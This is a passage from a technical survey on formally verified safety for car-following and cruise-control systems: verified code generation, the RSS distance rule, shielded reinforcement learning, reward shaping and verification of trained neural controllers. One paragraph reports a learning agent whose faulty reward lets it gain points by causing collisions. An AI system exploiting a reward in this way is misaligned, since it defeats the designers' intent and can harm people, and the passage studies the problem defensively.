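A correct monitor formula still has to run on a computer that rounds numbers. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built VeriPhy, a set of tools that turns a verified hybrid program into machine code, with proofs linking each stage to the next. On each pass through its loop, the generated program calls the untrusted controller, checks the proposed action, substitutes the fallback if necessary and sends the result to the motors. It then reads the sensors and checks the observed motion. Bohrer and colleagues require a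 proof that the fallback passes the controller monitor in every state where the invariant holds, because otherwise the program might replace one bad action with another.

The proof uses real numbers of unlimited precision, whereas VeriPhy represents each number by two 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound, and rounds them outwards. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. For example, if the left side of the safe-distance test lies between 69.08 and 69.10 metres and the right side between 69.09 and 69.11, the ranges overlap and the result is unknown. The program treats an unknown result as a rejection and brakes. Rounding can therefore cause unnecessary braking, but it cannot cause the program to accept an unsafe action.

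The programmer also has to choose suitable units. Bohrer and colleagues' test robot measures distance in micrometres, which works over 75 centimetres. If a car measured its speed in millimetres per second, the square of any speed above about 46 m/s would not fit in a signed 32-bit integer. VeriPhy detects such overflows and replaces the result with infinity, so any test that needs the square would fail, and the car would brake whenever it exceeded that speed.

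VeriPhy also relaxes the check on motion. The robot's model lets it set its speed v directly and stop at once. Its monitor does not require the distance d to an obstacle to shrink by exactly vt. It requires only that the robot still has room for the rest of the cycle:

`0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)`

The safety proof requires only this, so a robot that moves a little slower than commanded does not trigger an alarm. Bohrer and colleagues ran the code on a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s and a control cycle of up to 220 milliseconds. One controller was designed to jump to top speed near an obstacle. The monitor rejected the command, the fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it.

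If the check on motion fails, the program leaves its loop and hands control to unverified recovery code. The guarantee also depends on the programs that read the sensors and drive the motors, on the arithmetic solver used in the proofs, and on the untrusted controller being unable to write to the monitor's memory. Bohrer and colleagues generated code for the robot, for a train controller and for a model with controlled acceleration, but not for car following. Their robot is slow enough that they treat its stopping distance as a small fixed margin, but stopping distance is most of the car-following problem.

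### An industrial rule with the same formula

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. The full rule covers more than following, but for two cars in one lane it sets a minimum distance. In the symbols used here, with ε as the follower's response time, this is:

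`d_min = max(0, εv_f + Aε²/2 + (v_f + Aε)²/(2b) − v_l²/(2B))`

| Term in RSS | Meaning | Counterpart in the 2011 test |
|---|---|---|
| εv_f + Aε²/2 | Distance the follower covers before it responds | The same expression, counted once |
| (v_f + Aε)²/(2b) | Distance it then needs to stop | v_f²/(2b) plus A/b times the expression above |
| v_l²/(2B) | Distance the leader needs to stop | The same term, on the other side of the inequality |
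| max(0, …) | The required distance is never negative | None; the invariant requires the follower to be behind the leader |

For the follower at 25 m/s and the leader at 20 m/s, both rules require a gap of 44.1 metres. Unlike the 2011 model, RSS lets an engineer enter a follower with better brakes than the leader. Koopman and colleagues found that the RSS formula fails in that case.

*Slow Down, Move Over* supplies the machine-checked proof for longitudinal RSS, expressing the rule as a hybrid program and proving in KeYmaera X that no collisions occur. It then translates the program into Python by steps that preserve the proof, and runs the code in a simulator with monitors derived from the model. The monitors measure how closely the simulated cars match the model, and if a test of unverified code ends in a collision, the engineer can trace the failure to the model.

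Mobileye itself claims more for RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present it as an interpretable mathematical model for safety assurance, and describe a driving system built around it that they say could scale to millions of cars. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes RSS as a "safety seal" on a self-driving car's decisions, so it checks another component's plans, much like a controller monitor. The paper also extends RSS to automatic braking for human drivers and claims a mathematical guarantee of safety when all road users comply, whereas the car-following theorem requires much less of the lead car. The RSS guarantee also doesn't measure how many accidents the rule prevents on real roads.

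Parts of RSS are harder to verify than the distance formula. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the rule is meant to separate assertive driving from aggressive driving, a distinction that depends on what a society accepts. The 2017 proposal gives equations for the cars' motion but does not state the rules of conduct in a formal logic, so nobody can prove what follows from them. *Algorithmic Ethics* adds a logic of obligations and permissions for this purpose, and deliberately leaves out the equations of motion.

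Running the check also requires choosing the constants. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model must take into account, including how hard the car ahead may brake. It does not require RSS or set the values. In the example above, lowering B from 8 to 6 m/s² reduces the required gap from 44.1 to 35.8 metres. The theorem holds for either value, but with B = 6 m/s² it does not cover a car ahead that brakes at 7 m/s².

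## Training a learner inside the verified set of actions

Because a learner has to try actions to find out how good they are, training is safe only if the monitor works from the first step. Fulton and Platzer (2018) call their method for this Justified Speculative Control (JSC). It applies the monitor before the agent chooses, so the agent explores only actions that the proof covers.

### One step of training

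Each step of JSC runs as follows.

1. The model monitor looks at the previous state, the last action and the current state, and checks whether the model allows that motion.
2. If it does, the controller monitor strikes out every action it rejects in the current state. The agent picks one of the rest, using whatever exploration rule its algorithm has.
3. If the model does not allow the motion, the agent may pick any action at all.
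4. The car acts, and the agent updates its table or network from the result.

The follower from the earlier example travels at 25 m/s behind a leader at 20 m/s, and it can accelerate at 2 m/s², hold its speed, or brake at 6 m/s². With a gap of 50 metres, all three actions pass the controller monitor, so the agent may try any of them. With a gap of 40 metres, only braking passes.

The third step is the "speculative" part. The controller monitor checks actions against the model, so once the model has failed, those checks no longer justify restricting the learner. An unrestricted choice may still be unsafe, and a later section compares other responses.

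The printed pseudocode never updates the action it passes to the model monitor, so in a direct copy, the monitor would compare every motion with the initial "do nothing" action. The formal definition in the same paper correctly uses the last action.

### The theorem and its premises

The theorem starts from a proved dL formula stating that every run of the program is safe if it begins in a suitable state. If the agent begins in such a state and the model is accurate, then every state the agent reaches under JSC is safe, however long it trains. The model is accurate if, in every state and after every action the program permits there, the real motion is one that the program's equations allow.

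The proof is by induction on the steps. The invariant holds at the start. If it holds at the current step and the last motion fitted the model, the agent must choose a permitted action. Because the model is accurate, the next motion also fits the model. The action and the motion together form one pass through the program's loop, which preserves the invariant.

This argument does not involve the reward, the learning algorithm or any probability. In their 2018 review *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer defend leaving probability out. They argue that a disturbance that occurs 5% of the time will probably occur on a long drive, so a safety analysis should not ignore it.

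The theorem has demanding premises. The model must be accurate in every state, including those the agent has not visited and the monitor has not checked. The agent must observe the whole state directly, which for car following means both speeds and the gap. It must also start inside the invariant. A follower travelling at 25 m/s behind a leader at 20 m/s needs a gap of 27.1 metres, so the theorem doesn't apply if it starts 20 metres behind.

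The agent must also have at least one permitted action in every state. If it has none, the formal version ends the run, which keeps the theorem true but leaves a moving car without a command. The 2011 program always permits braking at b or harder, but the agent's list of actions must include braking that hard. If the agent can brake at only 3 m/s² and b is 6 m/s², it has no permitted action as soon as the safe-distance test fails.

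False alarms matter more in JSC than in an ordinary shield because they lift the restriction on the agent, whereas in a shield they cause needless braking at worst. As the previous section showed, a follower that brakes to a standstill in the middle of a cycle can trigger a false alarm, and the agent would then be free to accelerate into the car ahead. The theorem therefore also requires the model monitor to accept every motion the real car can produce while the model is accurate.

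After training, an engineer may want to extract the policy and run it by itself. Fulton and Platzer extend the guarantee to extracted policies if they come with a known-safe fallback. A Q-table shows why the fallback is necessary. Suppose all entries start at zero, and in some state the monitor has only ever permitted braking. The agent learns that braking there is worth −3, but the entry for accelerating is still zero, so a policy that picks the highest entry would accelerate.

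### A model in relative distance

For their experiments, Fulton and Platzer built a simulator that they describe as based on the 2011 model of Loos and colleagues. To keep the number of states small, they replaced the positions and speeds of the two cars with two quantities, the gap d and the speed w at which the gap grows. When the follower is catching up, w is negative. Braking opens the gap with acceleration P, and accelerating closes it with acceleration C. (The paper calls these A and B, letters that have other meanings here.) The program is:

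`( (r := P ∪ (?Close; r := −C) ∪ (?(w = 0); r := 0)); t := 0; {d′ = w, w′ = r, t′ = 1 & t ≤ ε} )*`

The published listing lacks the reset t := 0. Without it, a single closing action could run much longer than ε if the clock started far below zero.

The follower may always open the gap. It may leave the relative speed alone if that speed is zero. To close the gap it must pass this test:

`Close:  d + wε − Cε²/2 ≥ (w − Cε)²/(2P)`

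The left side is the gap that remains after closing for ε seconds. The right side is the distance the follower then needs to stop catching up. The invariant is d ≥ w²/(2P). While the follower opens the gap, d and w²/(2P) both change at the rate w, so their difference stays constant.

Neither car's speed over the road appears anywhere in the program. At equal speeds w is zero, and the test reduces to

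`d ≥ (Cε²/2)(1 + C/P)`

If the follower can brake at P = 6 m/s² and accelerate at C = 2 m/s², and the delay is ε = 0.1 seconds, it may accelerate at any gap above 1.33 centimetres, whether the cars are crawling or travelling at 30 m/s. With the same follower and delay, and a leader that can brake at 8 m/s², the 2011 test requires a gap of 22.8 metres when both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, about 1,700 times as much.

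The 2011 test also gives 1.33 centimetres if both speeds are zero. The relative model is in effect the stop-line model in the leader's frame of reference, with the leader's rear bumper as the stop line and the closing speed as the car's speed. This description is correct if the leader's speed never changes.

The gap's acceleration is the leader's acceleration minus the follower's, so a follower that brakes at 6 m/s² gives the gap an acceleration of 6 m/s² only while the leader holds its speed. A real leader can brake. If it brakes at 8 m/s² at the same moment, the gap's acceleration is −2 m/s². A gap of 1.33 centimetres then shrinks to 3 millimetres after one control cycle, and the cars touch about 15 milliseconds later. To keep the gap's acceleration at 6 m/s², the follower would have to brake at 14 m/s². The proof therefore protects a follower only if the leader's braking cannot reduce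 the follower's braking relative to the leader, and an agent trained in this simulator never encounters a leader whose braking does so.

### Safe but far behind

Fulton and Platzer trained one agent with JSC and one with plain Q-learning in a simulator that matched the model exactly. They then ran each policy from all 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. A run counted as "fall behind" if the follower lost the leader, and as "steady" if it neither lost nor hit the leader.

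| Training steps | JSC: crash | JSC: fall behind | JSC: steady | Plain: crash | Plain: fall behind | Plain: steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 12,538 | 310 | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The zeros confirm that the monitors work as the theorem requires, but they are not evidence of learning, because an agent that picked permitted actions at random would also have scored zero. An agent that always braked would have scored zero too, but it would have fallen behind the leader from nearly every start. After 100,000 steps, the constrained agent performed similarly, losing the leader from 96% of the starts.

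The paper's text states that the constrained agent fell behind from significantly fewer states than the plain agent, but its table shows more than five times as many. The plain agent had less opportunity to fall behind because it usually crashed first. The paper also concludes that learning is more efficient under the constraint, and the constrained agent did follow steadily from 473 starts, compared with 72 for the plain agent. Among starts that did not end in a crash, though, the constrained agent followed steadily from 3.7% and the plain agent from 3.1%. After 10,000 steps, the plain agent had the higher rate, 4.0% to 2.4%. The comparison is rough because the crash-free starts differ between the agents. Even so, most of the constrained agent's advantage seems to come from runs that would otherwise have ended in a crash, with little sign that it learned to follow better.

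The naive learning method probably explains much of the poor following. The proof could not have helped, because it establishes only that the gap never closes completely. A liveness proof shows that a system can reach a goal, such as the follower eventually reaching its desired gap. Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, suggests using liveness proofs in training. They often contain a function that measures progress toward the goal, and the agent could earn reward for progressing faster than the proof guarantees. He lists this as an open challenge.

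Fulton and Platzer also ran experiments with injected disturbances, which a later section covers.

### Masking, replacing and projecting

Action masking removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. It is easy with a table or a short list of actions. Many newer algorithms instead train a network that assigns a probability to each action, then draw an action at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the network assigns 70% to accelerating, 20% to holding and 10% to braking, and the monitor forbids accelerating. Masking then rescales holding to 67% and braking to 33%.

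Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, warn that sampling actions from probabilities rescaled over the verified set may interfere with training, because the actions no longer come from the distribution the network has learned. Using the rescaled probabilities in the training update as well removes this mismatch, but requires changing the training algorithm.

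This approach changes the agent's environment and leaves the agent itself unchanged. The agent proposes an action, and if the monitor rejects it, a wrapper picks one of the permitted actions with equal probability. In the example, the 70% probability of accelerating, which is forbidden, is split equally between the two permitted actions, so the follower holds its speed with a probability of 55% and brakes with a probability of 45%. The agent therefore learns as if accelerating sometimes made the car hold its speed or brake.

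Hunt and colleagues prove that every policy in the wrapped environment behaves exactly like some policy in the original environment that takes only permitted actions, with the same expected reward. The reverse also holds. A learning algorithm that finds the best policy in the wrapped environment therefore also finds the best permitted policy. That policy may not be the best harmless one, because a strict monitor excludes some harmless policies too. As Mitsch puts it, shielding confines optimisation to options that engineers have designed and verified.

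The wrapper chooses the replacement at random because, if it always substituted full braking, proposing to accelerate would have the same result as proposing to brake, and the agent would not learn to stop proposing the forbidden action. With a random replacement, a forbidden proposal has the average value of the permitted actions, which is never higher than the value of the best one. This works only if at least two actions are permitted. When the follower is 40 metres behind and only braking is permitted, the replacement is always braking, so the agent learns nothing about its own proposal in the states where a mistake is most dangerous.

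If the acceleration can take any value, a third option is projection, which replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. The size of the change depends on the envelope. At the 40-metre gap, a proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² fails the all-or-nothing test of the 2011 model, and the nearest permitted action is braking at 6 m/s². A test that used the proposed acceleration instead of the maximum A would permit anything up to about 0.19 m/s², so projection would change the car's motion only slightly.

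Such a test needs its own proof, and the obvious formula has a trap. For a car that approaches a fixed obstacle, it is

`2b·gap > v² + (a + b)(aε² + 2εv)`

where a is the proposed acceleration. Hunt and colleagues give a test of this form in an introductory example. Take a car rolling at 0.2 m/s that proposes to brake gently at 2 m/s², with b = 6 and ε = 0.5. The right side is negative, so the test passes at any gap, although the car will still roll another centimetre. The formula goes wrong because it assumes that the car brakes for the full half second, which would leave it moving backwards. Mild braking that stops the car within a cycle needs a separate condition.

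Projection also removes the learner's feedback about its mistakes. Every proposal above 0.19 m/s² produces the same motion and the same reward, so the network doesn't learn to propose a lower acceleration. It comes to rely on the correction, and the car would be unsafe without projection.

Fulton and colleagues tried subtracting a penalty from the reward of an image-based learning agent whenever the monitor rejected a proposed action. The penalty lowered the agent's overall performance and did not steer it away from unsafe states. These were preliminary experiments with one system, and a penalty of a different size or form might work better.

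### Putting the proof into the reward

A flat penalty is the same for a narrow miss and a gross violation. *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Qian and Mitsch, 2023) replaces the monitor's yes or no with a number that measures how close the decision was. Each inequality is converted to the margin by which it holds, which is negative if the inequality fails. When two conditions are joined by "and", the result is the smaller of their numbers, and when they are joined by "or", it is the larger. A negative final result means the monitor rejected the action.

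The follower 40 metres behind proposes an acceleration of 1 m/s², which fails all three options. It exceeds the braking option's limit of −6 m/s² by 7, and the gap is 4.1 metres too short to pass the safe-distance test. The option to stand still requires a speed of zero, but the follower is moving at 25 m/s. The smallest of these violations sets the penalty at −4.1, which the agent receives immediately rather than after a crash.

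At a gap of 50 metres, the distance test has 5.9 metres to spare, but the proposed acceleration is only 1 m/s² below the limit A, so the score is 1. Braking at 3 m/s² for no reason would raise the score to 5. Another problem is that the score compares metres with metres per second squared. Qian and Mitsch were aware of both problems. In their main scheme, the score counts only when it is negative, because rewarding large margins could make the agent too cautious. They also provide functions that rescale individual parts of the score without changing their sign.

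The test used a single car that had to drive as fast as possible under changing speed limits. Its braking formula is closely related to the car-following one but uses the next speed limit in place of the leader's speed. Training with the monitor-based penalty settled after about 1,250 epochs (rounds of training), compared with 3,000 for a reward with a hand-written speeding penalty. The two runs also used learning rates that differed by a factor of ten, so the reward may not be the only cause of the difference. The baseline agent still scored best on the hand-written reward, and the others drove further below the limit.

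Some agents trained with the monitor-based penalty broke the speed limit when a lower one was coming up. The equivalent in car following is approaching a slower leader, when the follower must brake early. A penalty only discourages violations, and an agent may still commit them because other rewards outweigh the penalty or because it has not learned to avoid them. Qian and Mitsch suggest stronger penalties and recommend adding a shield.

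Qian and Mitsch also tried a more careful kind of reward shaping, which gives every state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole trip the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. No action can change that, so the best policy stays the same. *Beyond Pixels* (2026), a paper on robot learning, proves that this still holds when the potential also depends on an extra variable that the original reward ignores. The cancellation requires the same γ in the shaping and in the learning algorithm, and Qian and Mitsch set it to 1 in the shaping.

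This property also limits how much potentials can improve safety. If tailgating is optimal under the original reward, it remains optimal after shaping. The potential can only help the agent find the optimal policy sooner.

Reward shaping and shielding can be combined. An agent trained only behind a shield may do worse once the shield is removed. Qian and Mitsch cite earlier work that found that shields during training can harm safety in operation unless the agent also learns to return to safe states. Mitsch proposes shaping the reward so that the monitor rarely intervenes, then trying to prove that the trained network obeys the constraint, and keeping the monitor for the regions where the proof fails.

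### Learning from camera images

All of this assumes that the agent knows the gap and the speeds, which a simulator can supply. Hunt and colleagues trained agents on images instead. Before training the agents, they taught an object detector to locate the objects that matter for safety. They needed only one picture of each object and one of the background, because a program generated the detector's training images by pasting the objects at random places on the background. During the agents' training, the monitor checked each proposed action against the detected positions, and the wrapper replaced rejected actions.

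The agent's own network receives the whole image, so the agent can pursue rewards tied to things the detector ignores. In one task, the agent collects X-shaped objects that the detector never locates, while the monitor keeps it away from O-shaped ones.

Their safety theorem uses the same step-by-step argument as JSC and adds the assumption that every detected position is within a known distance of the true one. The verified model must then include a margin for this error. If each car's position can be wrong by 5 centimetres, the gap between two cars can be wrong by 10.

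In their ACC task, a follower has to keep a fixed distance from a leader without hitting it or falling too far behind. The monitor comes from a model in the tutorial by Quesel and colleagues. The follower learns through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that changes the network in small steps. The table gives medians over at least four runs, with unsafe actions counted throughout training.

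| Task | Reward, plain PPO | Reward, constrained PPO | Unsafe actions, plain | Unsafe actions, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting X's, avoiding O's | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Clearing up among obstacles | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The constraint raised the reward substantially only in the ACC task. *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Environment*, a page of the software's documentation, offers an explanation. The objects move along a single line, and the agent earns its reward close to the object it must not hit. An unconstrained agent keeps crashing when it explores there, while a constrained one can stay and learn. This result is better evidence that a constraint can help an agent follow well than the 2018 experiment was, though the ACC task is the simplest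 of the four.

The clearing-up task has a faulty reward. The agent earns points for picking up litter, and hitting an obstacle removes it and scatters new litter, so the agent can gain points by causing collisions. The constraint prevents these collisions because it does not depend on the reward.

The assumptions that Hunt and colleagues call "mild and reasonable" for most practical systems are hard to accept for a camera on a public road. If a detector misses the car ahead in a single image, its error exceeds any bound, and Hunt and colleagues' detector had to recognise only a few simple shapes of constant size. Small errors also matter if the car has to calculate speeds from positions. Two gap readings taken a tenth of a second apart, each wrong by up to 10 centimetres, can put the relative speed off by 2 m/s. If the car estimates a leader's speed as 30 m/s when it is actually 28 m/s, it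 overestimates the leader's stopping distance by 7.25 metres, assuming that the leader brakes at 8 m/s².

Hunt and colleagues' system also has no model monitor. If the leader brakes harder than the model allows, the wrapper keeps enforcing the constraint even though its guarantee no longer holds. JSC at least detects the mismatch and drops the constraint.

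## Proving that a trained network obeys the constraint

A monitor compares every proposed action with the envelope while the car drives. But after training, a network is a fixed function from measurements to an acceleration, so one can try to prove in advance that the monitor would never reject its output. Teuber and colleagues do this with a method called VerSAILLE and a tool, NCubeV, for the part of the proof that concerns the network.

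### What the network has to satisfy

VerSAILLE takes two formulas from a model that someone has already verified in dL. One is the invariant. The other is the controller monitor, with the network's output as the proposed action. The network must meet this condition:

`in every state:  invariant → monitor`

In the earlier example of a follower 40 metres behind a slower leader, the invariant holds but the monitor accepts only braking between 6 and 8 m/s². A network that brakes at 5.9 m/s² in that state violates the condition, and a single violation makes the proof fail. At a gap of 20 metres the invariant is false, so the theorem doesn't cover that state and the condition allows any output from the network.

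The condition contains no differential equations and no time limit, but it implies safety for a trip of any length, by the same induction as for JSC. Wherever the invariant holds, the network outputs an action that the verified program allows, and the program's proof guarantees that the invariant still holds at the next decision, so there is no need to simulate the network and the car together.

Teuber and colleagues write the network as a hybrid program that sets the acceleration to the value the network computes. If the condition holds, every run of this program that starts where the theorem applies is also a run of the envelope, so the envelope's safety proof covers it too. Engineers can therefore do the proof about the physics once and reuse it for every network they train.

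A network trained on gaps of up to 100 metres may behave oddly at 500, so VerSAILLE lets the engineer restrict the proof to a range of values. An extra test in the model, applied after each motion, discards any run that has left the range. The guarantee therefore does not cover a follower that drops too far behind, but it applies again once the follower returns to the range, provided the invariant holds at that point.

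The all-or-nothing test of the 2011 model would suit this method poorly. The networks NCubeV handles are continuous, so a tiny change in the gap cannot make their output jump. To brake at 6 m/s² everywhere the test fails, such a network would already have to brake almost that hard just before the test fails. Teuber and colleagues use a model with a more gradual test.

### The cruise-control model

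Their ACC model uses the gap d and the speed w at which the gap grows, like the relative model that Fulton and Platzer used for training. It assumes that the leader drives at a constant speed. The network proposes r, the acceleration of the gap, which ranges from −C to P and is positive when the follower brakes. (The published formulas are inconsistent about this sign.) The invariant is d > 0 ∧ 2Pd ≥ w².

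The monitor always permits full braking. It permits holding the relative speed if the invariant would survive one cycle of it. Any other value of r has to pass this test:

`2P(d + wε + rε²/2) > (w + rε)²  ∧  (w + rε < 0 ∨ w > 0 ∨ w² < 2rd)`

The first inequality requires that, at the end of the cycle, the follower can still avoid a collision. The part in brackets covers the case where the follower brakes so hard that the gap shrinks and then grows again within one cycle. The gap is then smallest partway through the cycle, at d − w²/(2r), and the last inequality ensures that this minimum is positive. A test without such a condition can approve an action that leads to a collision between two decisions, as in the previous section's example of a car rolling slowly towards an obstacle.

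In the experiment, P and C are both 100 and ε is 0.1. At a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, the invariant holds because 2·100·5 = 1,000 exceeds 25² = 625. The constraint forbids holding that speed, because the gap would fall to 2.5, and 2·100·2.5 = 500 is less than 625. The network has to brake at 21.6 or more.

If the units are metres and seconds, an acceleration of 100 is about ten times that of gravity, far beyond what any road car can reach. However, the proof still holds in other units. If one unit of time lasts four seconds, the same equations describe a car that brakes at 6.25 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.4 seconds. The network's inputs and output would have to be rescaled to match.

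### Why ordinary verifiers fail, and what NCubeV does

NCubeV searches for a counterexample, a state in which the invariant holds and the monitor rejects the network's output. If there is none, the network meets the condition.

Standard tools for verifying neural networks determine whether any input in a given region leads to an output in one of a list of forbidden regions. Each region must have flat sides, meaning that it is described by linear inequalities that must all hold. The ACC condition doesn't fit this format. It contains the square of the relative speed and the product of the acceleration and the gap, which give curved boundaries, and it nests "and" and "or" several levels deep.

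NCubeV's Mosaic algorithm divides the inputs into regions that don't overlap, then collects everything the nested formula forbids in each region. For ACC, this produces 20 queries for the network verifier. Multiplying out the formula into a list of simple cases could instead produce about 2,400 combinations. Many of them cover the same inputs and differ only in what they forbid, so checking each one separately would mean analysing the same part of the network repeatedly.

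NCubeV adds straight-edged approximations of the curves. As a crude example, for closing speeds between 50 and 100, the invariant requires a minimum gap that rises from 12.5 to 50. A verifier could cover every state that satisfies the invariant in that speed range by examining all states with a gap of at least 12.5. This would include a closing speed of 60 at a gap of 13, although the invariant requires a gap of 18 at that speed. If the network does something forbidden there, the counterexample is false because the state is outside the invariant.

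To remove false counterexamples, NCubeV uses the fact that the networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), nodes that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Around each counterexample there is a region of inputs where no node switches between these two behaviours, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula. NCubeV inserts this formula into the original curved condition, which leaves only the gap and the relative speed as unknowns. An exact arithmetic solver can then decide whether the violation is real. Teuber and colleagues prove that the procedure finds every violation within the chosen range and reports no false ones.

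The alternative is to give a general-purpose solver the entire network and the curved condition in one formula. Of six such solvers tested on the larger network, none could determine whether it satisfied the condition, and three were still running after 12 hours.

### What the ACC experiment found

Teuber and colleagues trained two networks with PPO, which Hunt and colleagues also used. The smaller has two layers of 64 ReLUs and the larger has four. They ran NCubeV on a laptop processor, covering gaps from 0 to 100 and relative speeds from −200 to 200. The table gives the run times in seconds.

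| Approximation of the curves | Small network | Large network | Large network, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 228 | 277 |
| Coarse | 47 | 87 | 124 |
| Medium | 53 | 300 | 70 |
| Fine | 92 | 139 | 102 |

The coarse approximation did better than no approximation every time, but finer ones did not reliably help. They give the verifier more regions to process, and Teuber and colleagues suspect that their simplification method sometimes makes the fit worse.

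The large network was unsafe. It chose a forbidden action for about 3% of its inputs, concentrated near the edge of the invariant, where the follower has little room left. A forbidden action doesn't always cause a crash, because a later decision may prevent it. But Teuber and colleagues started simulations in the regions that NCubeV had found and produced a run that ended in a collision. The collision followed a wrong decision at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25, the state in the example above.

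They then trained the network further, starting about 13% of the training runs inside the counterexample regions. After two rounds, NCubeV certified the network everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 with relative speeds between −2 and 0.1. One likely reason retraining did not fix this region is that the required response changes so fast there. At a closing speed of 2, the minimum braking the monitor allows rises from 25 at a gap of 0.08 to the full 100 at a gap of 0.02. An emergency brake can take over in this region. Because the monitor always permits full braking, the network and the brake together satisfy the condition in every state.

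For the small network, Teuber and colleagues report run times but not the verification result. They also give no figures for how well the retrained network follows the lead car, and the certificate does not measure this.

### Following the car forward in time

Most tools that verify a neural controller together with the car use reachability analysis. They start from a set of possible states and compute, step by step, a larger set that is certain to contain every state the system can reach. If that set contains no forbidden state, the system is safe for the period of driving that the computation covers.

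The ARCH workshop on verifying hybrid systems runs an annual competition that includes an adaptive cruise control benchmark for tools that prove properties of trained networks. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's controller, a network with five layers of 20 nodes that imitates a conventional optimising controller. The follower starts 79 to 100 metres behind the leader at 30 to 30.2 m/s, and the leader starts at 32 to 32.2 m/s. The leader then receives a command to brake at 2 m/s². For five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the follower covers in 1.4 seconds, a total of about 52 metres at the start. CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, proved in 3.1 seconds that the network meets this requirement.

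The result covers a narrow situation in which the leader brakes gently, at 2 m/s², and is still travelling at about 23 m/s after five seconds. Such proofs can't be chained together to cover a longer trip, because the cars end up in states outside the starting set. However, the benchmark models the cars in more detail than the dL models do, since it includes air drag on both cars and the time acceleration takes to build up after a command. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, published in July 2026, which covered four tools and 12 benchmarks.

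Teuber and colleagues also ran reachability tools from the 2022 competition on their own large network, using a starting set with only 0.009% of the states that NCubeV covers. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for one control cycle of 0.1 seconds. The other tools, including CORA, reached no verdict. NCubeV took 124 seconds to certify the retrained network for the whole range of states and unlimited time. The comparison favours NCubeV because it starts from a finished proof about the physics, whereas the reachability tools have to compute the motion.

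One cycle would be enough if a tool could show that no state inside the invariant leads outside it. Teuber and colleagues tried this with NNV, but NNV needs regions with flat sides and the invariant has a curved edge, so they had to approximate it. A region slightly larger than the invariant includes states from which no controller can avoid a crash, so the proof fails for every network. A slightly smaller region leaves out the states near the edge, which are the most dangerous. With one such approximation, NNV reported part of the original large network's range as safe despite the network's known counterexamples.

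Other researchers train a second function alongside the controller to serve as an invariant. This approach can also establish safety for unlimited time, but only if the learned invariant is itself verified. According to Teuber and colleagues, such work had not gone beyond networks of 30 nodes in comparable settings.

### Controllers learned from human drivers

Instead of verifying a neural network, one can learn a controller in a form that existing tools already accept. Lin, Verwer and Dolan (2019), in *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data*, learned one from recordings of motorway traffic. Their controller switches between several modes depending on the gap, the relative speed and the follower's own speed. In each mode a short formula sets the acceleration:

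`a_f = C₁(v_l − v_f) + C₂(gap − desired gap)`

The desired gap grows with the follower's speed. An algorithm fits the modes, the switching rules and the constants to the data. The result translates exactly into the input language of SpaceEx, a reachability tool for systems whose equations are linear within each mode. The controller returns to its initial state in situations that never occurred in the data.

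SpaceEx found that the controller was not collision-free. The controller's training data contained no collisions or near-collisions, so it had no examples of hard braking. Lin and colleagues calculate that a version with one mode would brake at no more than about 1.7 m/s² even when closing on the leader at 33 m/s, although the modelled car could brake at 4 m/s². They therefore added a state that applies the brakes fully when the follower is less than a set time behind the leader, and they suggest two seconds for motorways. SpaceEx verified the controller with this addition.

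It also verified a follower that chose its acceleration at random and had the same emergency rule. The safety therefore comes entirely from the hand-written rule, which acts as a shield, and the learned part affects only how the car drives when the rule isn't in force. With or without the emergency rule, the learned part reproduced human driving on recorded trips more closely than a conventional controller or a neural network did. The rule made the ride rougher, raising average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) about tenfold, but jerk stayed below the human drivers' level.

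The proof covers less than the phrase "collision-free" suggests. In the motorway setting the leader may brake at up to 4 m/s² but never drops below 22 m/s, so the proof does not cover a leader that brakes to a stop. Suppose the follower is travelling at 33 m/s, two seconds (66 metres) behind a leader doing 22 m/s, and both brake at 4 m/s². When the leader stops after 5.5 seconds, the gap is 5.5 metres, but the follower is still doing 11 m/s and needs 15 metres to stop, so it hits the leader. Lin and colleagues also left out reaction delays, because SpaceEx cannot keep track of past values.

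They tested a second emergency rule, based on braking distance, and SpaceEx verified it for every controller they tried. They advise against the rule because it requires long gaps, which lead to poor following and traffic jams.

### Advance proof or run-time check

Checking an action takes almost no computation, whatever the network's size. Proving a property of the network in advance gets harder as the network grows, in the worst case exponentially with the number of ReLUs. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified, which advise pilots on avoiding mid-air collisions, have 270 ReLUs, and the verifier NCubeV took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours on each. Such a proof also requires the network's inputs to be quantities that appear in the model. A condition on gaps and speeds therefore can't be proved directly for a network that reads camera images, though a run-time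 monitor can still check that network's output if a separate detector supplies the gap and the speeds.

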